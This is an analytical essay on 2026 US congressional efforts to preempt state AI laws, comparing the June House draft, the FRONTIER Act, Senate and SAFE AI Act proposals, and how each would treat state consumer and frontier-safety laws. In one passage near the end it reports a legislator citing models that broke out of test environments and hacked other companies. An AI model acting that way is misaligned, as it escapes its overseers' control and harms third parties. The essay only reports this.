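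Ball's plan would provoke more opposition than Obernolte and Trahan's. Fortune (2026) reported that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states had restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children, so legislators in both parties stood to lose laws their states had passed. Obernolte and Trahan avoided most of that opposition by leaving state laws on AI use in place.

The draft did, however, address Ball's strongest example of a dangerous consumer bill, Tennessee's proposed felony for training models that can form emotional relationships with users. The best argument for dividing authority between development and use is that one state's rule about training can bind the whole country, while a rule about use can be limited to that state.

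Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a third bargain, in which Congress would preempt certain state AI laws and write its own consumer protections. Her bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would also turn the December 2025 executive order into law (Loring, 2026, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*). MultiState describes provisions on consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. The bill offered parents and musicians federal rules to replace the state ones, but those subjects are so contentious that it would have been harder to pass than a bill about frontier models alone.

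### The dispute over the word "model"

Obernolte and Trahan's compromise depended on courts being able to separate development from use. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training goals, adjusting its weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

Bullock thought a court would read the ban broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compared it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. A ban on laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any law that mentions it. The federal anti-spam law is much narrower. It displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court can decide whether a state law is displaced by reading its text. Bullock placed the draft's wording between these two and expected courts to apply a functional test, judging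 a law by what it makes companies do, whatever its stated subject.

The Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris* shows how such a test works. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Court held that federal law preempted the ban because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by writing its rules as sales bans. By the same reasoning, a state could not force a company to retrain a model by banning the sale of chatbots that had not been retrained.

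On this reading, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's law, AB 2013, parts of California's privacy rules, and a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was unsure whether it would displace state chatbot laws. He was more worried about laws states had not yet passed, since legislators in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would face more capable models and might want stricter rules. Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed, but passing it as written would do more harm than good.

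Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an article in his newsletter Out of Control, that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft said AI *model* development. The draft defines a model as the numerical weights that a program learns from data. A hiring program or a chatbot is a product built around a model, and states usually regulate the product. When Colorado's law refers to a "developer", it mostly means a company that builds such a product, and Obernolte and Trahan would treat building it as use.

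Chilson conceded that the ban would cover the frontier laws, the parts of AB 2013 about training data, and some of California's privacy rules. He doubted that a law on AI products would "specifically" regulate model development just because it led a company to change its model. He thought the ban would displace few other laws even if courts applied Bullock's functional test, because companies can usually comply by changing the product around the model.

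Chilson is right about the text, and Bullock's summary of the bargain makes the ban sound wider than it was. But Chilson stresses that only a few companies train frontier models, and the ban covered models of any size. A vendor that trains a small program on old job applications to score new ones is a model developer under the draft, because the program's weights are learned from data. Many companies that make hiring and lending software do something like this.

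The other weakness in Chilson's reading is that it conflicts with the list from Trahan's office. On his reading, SB 942 should survive intact because a watermark appears on what a product generates after its release, but Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt part of the law. If Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, thought the ban covered a watermarking law, a judge might too.

### Four state laws under the draft

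| State law | Main duties | Chilson's reading | Bullock's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier frameworks and incident reports | Falls | Falls |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Falls where it covers model training | Almost certainly falls |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, correction and human review of automated decisions | Mostly stands | Almost certainly falls |
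| Idaho SB 1297 | Chatbot disclosures, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors | Stands | Could go either way |

SB 53 is easy to classify as a law on development, because it makes developers explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the draft's definition of development includes that decision almost word for word. SB 53's requirement that developers report harm caused by models already on the market might have survived a literal reading, since the draft let states regulate what happens after deployment. But Obernolte and Trahan clearly meant to replace California's incident reports too, so the wording was a drafting flaw.

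AB 2013 concerns training data, and choosing and using that data is part of developing a model. Bullock, Chilson and Trahan's office all expected the draft to displace at least part of the law. Since AB 2013 is a consumer law, the draft would have removed some state consumer protection even on the narrowest reading.

Whether SB 26-189 would survive depends on which of its duties a company is trying to avoid. A Denver employer that buys software to rank applicants can provide the notices, corrections and human review that Colorado requires without changing the model. These duties should therefore survive even Bullock's test, under which a duty falls if a company can realistically comply only by changing how it develops the model. Bullock does not explain why the whole law would fall, and he probably overstates the danger that it would.

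The vendor's duties are more open to challenge. Colorado requires the vendor to give the employer documentation about the software. If the vendor trained the ranking model itself and had to describe that training, it could argue that Colorado was regulating model development. A vendor that used someone else's model would have a weaker argument. Two companies selling similar products could therefore have different duties in Colorado, depending on who trained the model.

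Idaho's SB 1297, the Conversational AI Safety Act, applies to whoever offers a chatbot to the public. Chilson lists ways to comply without retraining the model, such as disclosures in the interface, filters on the chatbot's answers, parental controls and a procedure for referring suicidal users to help. The law also exempts a company that trained a model from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. Bullock worries that some safeguards might work properly only if the developer builds them in during training. This objection is stronger against laws that require a result, such as a chatbot that never encourages self-harm, than against Idaho's, which mostly requires procedures.

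Chilson's reading is therefore closer to the text for the duties that matter most to consumers, but Bullock's is a fair warning about what companies would argue in court. A state could spend much of the three-year ban litigating which reading is correct.

### Whether states can fix bias without reaching developers

Even a narrow ban could weaken consumer laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that a company using someone else's model cannot repair it, because only the developer has the weights and training data. It adds that evidence of discrimination is often in records only the developer controls. On this view, a state that can regulate employers but not developers has no effective way to stop biased hiring software.

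The claim about proof is too strong. New York City's hiring audits measure disparities from the software's results alone. The draft would also have let people sue under ordinary discrimination law, and a court can order a developer to hand over its records. But if no state may require a developer to document how it trained and tested a model, the developer may have no useful records to hand over. An auditor who has only the results may also be unable to tell what caused a disparity or whether a fairer model was available.

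The claim about repair is partly true. An employer can change the cutoff score, have a person review rejections or stop using the software, all without retraining the model. But it can't correct the underlying fault for other customers, as the developer could. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers a state ban on using AI in hiring blunt and unlikely, and a developer would have less reason to fix its model if states could only put pressure on its customers.

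The group's argument could also backfire. The group says that laws on children's chatbots are "development-level requirements by definition" because the only way to comply is to train the model differently. If a court accepted that and applied Bullock's functional test, it would have to strike those laws down. Chilson's view that filters and other product changes are enough makes state laws look less useful as a solution, but it would protect them better.

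### Who opposed the June draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already started an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected to the loss of civil-rights and child-safety laws. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption.

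Much of this opposition concerned consumer laws that the draft purportedly preserved. Some opponents may have wanted to defend state authority on principle. But two lawyers who had studied the text disagreed about whether it preserved Colorado's and Idaho's laws, so a state legislator could reasonably have worried about losing them. The state legislators' letter is therefore weaker evidence that consumer laws lead people to defend frontier laws than it would be if everyone had agreed that the draft preserved consumer laws.

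Bullock expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the bill or become neutral, along with other opponents such as child-safety advocates, if the sponsors could show that their ban covered only the three frontier laws and others like them. He thought it was a mistake to threaten popular child-safety laws with a bill that offered children nothing in return. On this account, the sponsors might have had more support from people who wanted a federal safety law if consumer laws had not been at stake.

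The draft also disappointed people who wanted more preemption. Neither the 2025 moratorium, which Obernolte had supported, nor the White House's March recommendation would have spared a state AI law just because it regulated use. House Republicans worried that the draft would inhibit innovation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A Republican who cared mainly about the cost of fifty states' consumer rules had little reason to vote for a bill that kept those rules and added federal ones.

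ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House. Consumer laws had made it harder to satisfy both industry and Democrats. Preempting those laws would have won more industry support but lost the Democrats, while preserving them left industry with little to gain.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the terms

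On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It dropped the June draft's sections on the workforce, education and research, as well as the distinction between development and use. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead bars states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors were targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and closely related laws.

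This settled most of the dispute between Bullock and Chilson. AB 2013 would stand, because a summary of training data written to inform consumers does not concern catastrophic risk. Colorado's documentation duties would stand for the same reason, even for a vendor that had trained its own model. The bill also expressly protects state laws on harm to minors, so Idaho's rules for children would stand however a company complied with them.

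A consumer problem remains in the area for incident reporting, which includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives as an example the failure of a safety mitigation, whether or not it caused a catastrophe. If a state required companies to report each time their chatbots encouraged an adult to self-harm, a company that had trained its chatbot's model could argue that the FRONTIER Act barred the requirement. The exception for minors would not apply.

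The FRONTIER Act would override the main duties in California's SB 53, but it would leave states more room than the June draft, which would have blocked almost any state rule on how companies develop frontier models. The new bill covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports. Of the measures that Newsom told state agencies to study in September, it would bar mandatory outside verification, which is a form of auditing, but not necessarily a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Developers would probably argue that a shutdown requirement conflicted with the federal scheme, and they might win, but the state would have a case. State whistleblower protections also fall outside the three subjects, which matters because the new bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower section.

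The FRONTIER Act exempts state consumer laws more clearly than the June ban did, but Section 9 suspends state frontier laws with no expiry date. The June ban would have expired after three years, a limit Trahan's office had defended as a way of forcing Congress to stay engaged.

The federal duties became stronger in one important respect, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would discourage improvised decisions like the one about Fable 5.

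The sponsors also changed who had to comply. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition covers companies that spend heavily before they sell much, which the old threshold of $500 million in revenue would have excluded. In exchange, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Other large developers would need an annual check that they had followed their own frameworks.

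Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Purser had raised concerns about the June draft and credited the sponsors with listening to feedback. This supports the view that objections to broad preemption changed the bill, but both consumer advocates and safety researchers had made those objections, so the change can't be attributed to either group alone.

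### The Senate draft and the November proposals

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. By then senators were negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, reported by Reuters, that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

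None of the three state frontier laws contains a duty of care. If senators could pass a real one for frontier developers, many safety advocates might reasonably give up SB 53 for it. Civil-rights groups would have much less reason to accept that trade if the act also overrode their laws and the duty didn't address discrimination.

Two House proposals on November 19 took the opposite approach. Trahan called for a federal floor, four months after cosponsoring a bill that would have overridden the state frontier laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,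 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Maloy's support is a small piece of evidence that consumer laws can be a source of allies. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Utah regulates mental health chatbots but has no frontier safety law. Maloy may have wanted to protect her state's existing laws or objected to federal control in general, as some Republican opponents of the moratorium did. Either way, her position would also protect California's frontier law.

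The sponsors gave more attention to recent incidents than to any consumer issue. Jacobs mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited warnings from experts. Democrats had also won the House two weeks earlier, which gave Trahan less reason to offer Republicans preemption. These events explain the timing better than consumer laws do, since states had already enacted most of those laws when Trahan agreed to preemption in June.

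The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to start again. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, open for comments. House Democrats will be able to stop a bill that overrides consumer laws, but to pass any safety law of their own they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

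### Whether consumer laws raised the price

Consumer laws made the June draft harder to pass. They gave civil-rights groups, child-safety advocates and state legislators a reason to fight a bill that was mostly about frontier safety, and they let Houchin complain about a patchwork of state laws. But the setback was modest. Within seven weeks the sponsors had written a clearer exemption without giving up the core of their safety rules. The FRONTIER Act still stalled, which suggests that consumer laws were not the main obstacle by then.

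The claim that consumer laws strengthened the federal duties is harder to defend. In such a bargain, duties should weaken as preemption narrows, because industry gets less in return. From June to November, preemption narrowed in the House while proposals for emergency powers became more common. The most likely cause is frightening evidence about the models. The senators' draft combined the strictest duty with an override of state law.

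The defenders of consumer laws probably improved the terms on which states could keep regulating frontier AI. Their objections to a broad ban on development laws helped push the sponsors to limit it to three named subjects, which left room for state rules on matters such as emergency shutdown. But they did not save SB 53, and the loss of the expiry date shows how little protection frontier laws get when negotiators can satisfy consumer groups separately. The November proposals would protect both kinds of law but give industry almost nothing in exchange for its support. So if negotiators in 2027 need a concession, the three state frontier laws will still be easier to give up than the chatbot laws.
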